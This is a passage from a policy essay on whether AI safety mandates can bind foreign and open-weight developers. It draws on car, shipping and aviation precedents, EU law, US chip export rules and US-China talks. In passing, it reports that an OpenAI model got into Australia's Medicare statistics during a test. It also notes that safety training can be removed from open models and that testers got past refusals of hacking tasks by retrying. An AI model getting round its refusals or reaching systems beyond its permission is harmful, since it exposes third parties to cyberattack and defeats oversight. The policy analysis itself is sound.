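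Replacing a model doesn't undo harm it has already caused, such as the theft of passwords or someone learning how to build a weapon. It also doesn't affect copies outside the developer's control, including every copy of a model whose parameters are already public.

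## Binding foreign and open-weight competitors

The 1966 Act held imported cars to the same standards as American ones, so American carmakers couldn't fairly say that it favoured foreign competitors such as Volkswagen. The Act also exempted cars labelled for export, so an American company selling abroad had to meet only the standards of the country where it was selling.

A country can enforce safety standards on foreign cars because cars are large and each one has to come through a port. Even so, in the mid-1980s, people privately imported tens of thousands of European cars a year into the United States on a promise to modify them to meet its standards, and not everyone did the work properly. Congress tightened the rules in 1988.

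Without similar protection, domestic developers under an AI mandate could lose customers to competitors that don't have to comply. The mandate could also fail to keep people safe, because a model that no domestic regulator had checked could still harm them. Governments can do much more about lost customers than about unchecked models.

### Foreign ships and foreign airlines

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose the flag. After the Second World War many owners chose Liberia or Panama, where fees were low and supervision was light. In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil, which France had to clean up even though it had never certified the ship.

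France couldn't change Liberian law, but most ships need other countries' ports. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports and to share the results. An inspector can hold a dangerous ship in port until the owner repairs it. The authorities also publish the inspection record of each country's ships and can ban a ship that repeatedly fails inspection. Ships from countries that haven't ratified a safety treaty get no easier treatment, which removes one reason to register there.

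A country with a large market can also dictate how foreigners build their ships. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed a law in 1990 that gradually required tankers using American ports to have double hulls, whatever flag they flew. An international rule followed in 1992.

A country can't use port inspections to stop a ship that never enters its ports. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a single-hulled tanker registered in the Bahamas, broke up off Spain on its way from the Baltic towards Singapore. Its oil fouled the Spanish coast, though the ship was not due to stop there.

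Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether a foreign airline's own government supervises it to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If the government falls short, its airlines can't add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights, but the ban on new ones gave them a strong reason to want a better regulator at home.

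A similar rule for AI would admit any foreign model whose home regulator had tested it to an agreed standard. But no such standard exists for AI, whereas aviation regulators were enforcing standards that almost every country had already accepted under a 1944 treaty.

### What a government can keep out

If a foreign developer runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, a government can shut the developer out of the domestic market, much as it can a foreign airline. It can forbid businesses to buy the service and tell app stores to remove it. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Determined individuals can get around such restrictions by disguising their location, but a business such as a bank is unlikely to do so.

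Italians could still download DeepSeek's R1 model itself. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can never again monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Even without doing so, AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of some hacking tasks by trying again a few times. AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models. For example, an organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can change the model without warning.

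A mandate could still cover most commercial use of these models by forbidding cloud companies to host untested models for customers and other businesses to build them into products. This would protect domestic developers in their home market roughly as import rules protected carmakers. It would not stop a criminal from running a model on a private computer abroad, just as port inspections could not stop the *Prestige*, which did not enter a port where it could be inspected.

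Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the rapid spread of models as one of three reasons to regulate frontier developers, because copies let people get around safeguards. The paper also suggests that the best time to act is before a developer publishes a dangerous model, but a government can do that only for developers within its reach.

### How long the lead lasts

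A mandate that binds only the leading closed models is more useful if open-weight models are far behind. To measure the gap in general ability, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then looked for the last date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better than that open-weight model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. AISI compared models on hacking alone, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later estimate for hacking.

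| Measure | Date | How far the best open-weight model trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Hacking overall (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figure for general ability is probably too low. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include them in the comparison.

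The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps two closed models made in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it better at hacking than the earlier open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, but far behind the leading American models.

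A model can trail the leading models by half a year and still be dangerous. Browser makers sometimes publish a security fix before users receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

By AISI's figures, a mandate that made only the leading closed-model developers block help with hacking would keep that level of help from criminals for about four to seven months. AISI regards this as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. A power company would benefit fully only if it finished its repairs before an equally able open-weight model appeared, so two months would be soon enough and a year would be too late.

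The effect on competition depends on whether a mandate delays each release or slows research. If every American release came two weeks late but research continued at the same pace, a four-month lead would shrink to three and a half months and stay there. If the mandate slowed research by 10 percent, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months every year and disappear in a little over three years. This assumes that the followers don't depend on the leader. If they train their models on the leader's answers, a practice called distillation, slowing the leader would slow them too. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's results.

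A mandate can also miss foreign models because of how it defines the models it covers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. On Epoch's index, the model scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 17 times that estimate, so the Act wouldn't have covered Kimi K2.5 even if Moonshot had trained it in California.

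### Whether countries will race to be careless

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they don't expect governments to compete by tolerating accidents. Unlike the steamboat owner, a country that lets its hospitals adopt unreliable AI mostly bears the harm itself, so it gains little from lax rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with nuclear technology. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. The people who would suffer from an accident lived near the plants, and in many countries their opposition held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a government might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI companies win abroad, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. American talk of racing China was about developing models, and they found no matching rush to use those models haphazardly.

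Nuclear power is a less comforting example than it looks, because its accidents can harm people in other countries. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some farms until 2012. AI accidents have crossed borders too. When an OpenAI model got into Australia's Medicare statistics, Australians bore the consequences of a test that an American company had run under American rules. Like the steamboat owner, a purely self-interested government would ignore harm to others. If three-quarters of the expected harm fell on foreigners, a precaution that prevented $100 million of harm would be worth only $25 million to that government.

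Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is still persuasive about the use of AI in hospitals or cars, which is what they had in mind. But a country could be very careful with AI in its own hospitals and still race to build the most capable model, because governments justify racing by citing dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out: misuse, cyberattacks on other countries and military AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

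Hatz describes research in which Stafford and colleagues modelled such a race and found it particularly dangerous when the competitors were closely matched. In their model, investing in safety can sometimes increase the risk, because it encourages people to deploy immature systems sooner. This is only a model, but it is a reason to worry about a narrowing gap even if the leader is careful.

### The fear of losing to China

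Opponents of an American mandate say it would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and much of the world would end up using Chinese models. The commercial part of this argument has become more plausible. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because both can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

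Chinese models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a full-length simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model did worse.

A small increase in American costs matters less at prices like these, because customers who care mainly about price already have a reason to switch. If filters added 1 percent to the $85, the price would rise by 85 cents. A mandate that delayed releases by months would threaten American developers much more, since they charge higher prices largely because their models are better.

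Chinese developers already face rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national measures, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions they should refuse. China has a numerical pass mark for AI models, which the American laws lack.

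But the Chinese test mainly covers what a model says, including political speech that the government forbids. It does little to show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't stop a developer from publishing a less restricted model for foreigners. Developers' promises haven't made up for these limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index did not credit Z.ai with one.

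Complying with these rules takes Chinese developers time and money, which weakens the claim that a mandate would burden only Americans. But the rules do little to protect someone in Ohio whose water company is under attack.

### How far European law reaches

The EU AI Act treats foreign developers much as the 1966 Act treated foreign carmakers. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, which gives the regulator someone to deal with.

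The Act imposes fewer requirements on open models. A developer that publishes its model's parameters under a free licence doesn't need a representative and can skip much of the technical paperwork, though it must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. It loses these exemptions if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. By Epoch's estimate, Kimi K2.5 was below even that threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only after it identifies the risk.

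Altered copies are harder to deal with. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that. An order to withdraw the original model wouldn't reach the copies, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business.

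European rules sometimes spread without any of these powers. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A company that needs European customers may follow the European rule everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making two. Few developers would train a separate frontier model for Europe, so duties about training and testing could spread this way. Duties that a developer can easily meet by switching on a filter or leaving out a feature in one region are less likely to spread.

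A developer can also withhold a product from Europe. In September 2024 Meta published Llama 3.2 under a licence that withheld the image-reading versions from people and companies based in the EU. Apple delayed its AI features there the same year, though it blamed European competition law. Meta's licence could deter a large company, but it couldn't stop anyone in Europe from obtaining a copy.

Developers divided again over the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that declines the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. But the pattern suggests that Europe has the most influence over American companies with large European sales, and less over the competitors those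 companies complain about.

### Limits on chips and rented computers

Governments can also act before anyone trains a model, by controlling access to chips. Hatz reports that researchers often compare advanced chips with the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear weapons, because both are physical things that a country can count and withhold. The United States restricted the sale of its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere.

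A rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Chips already in a foreign data centre can also need a licence if their use changes. Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are, and a refusal to say is a warning sign. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

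The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would do about 2.6 × 10^22 a day. A company that rented this many could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in a little over seven months, but would need more than ten years for one of 10^26 operations. So the rule should hamper very large training runs much more than the smaller ones that have kept open-weight models close behind. A company could also combine the rented chips with any it has at home.

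The rule may not survive in its present form. The Commerce Department used to say that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. A company that lost business could use this history in court.

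Chip limits can also encourage a country to make its own chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the best chip it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, though.

The larger weakness is that chip limits aren't tied to safety. An airline can regain full access to the United States if its government improves its supervision of airlines, but a Chinese developer gains nothing under the November rule by testing its models well. Hatz describes a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", that is closer to the aviation system. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and restrict chips for countries that stayed out. Those countries might see this as a club that protects its members' lead, a complaint some have long made about nuclear agreements.

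### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the talks to include sharing the best ways to test advanced models. Sharing these methods could eventually lead to a common standard like the one airline regulators already have.

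Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it would place no duty on developers even if both countries kept to it. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

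Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A treaty binding developers in both countries therefore looked unlikely at the end of 2026. The early history of nuclear weapons also suggests that such a treaty is unlikely. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

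By that reasoning, China has little reason to accept limits that would preserve an American lead, and the United States has little reason to offer different ones while it thinks it is winning. They might still agree on something narrower, such as a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments have reason to fear an AI agent that breaks into a power grid by mistake, and each would want to know quickly that the other hadn't ordered the attack. The channel could help with that without either side revealing how it trains its models. Sharing test methods would be harder, because the other side may learn what to build from a good test for dangerous hacking.
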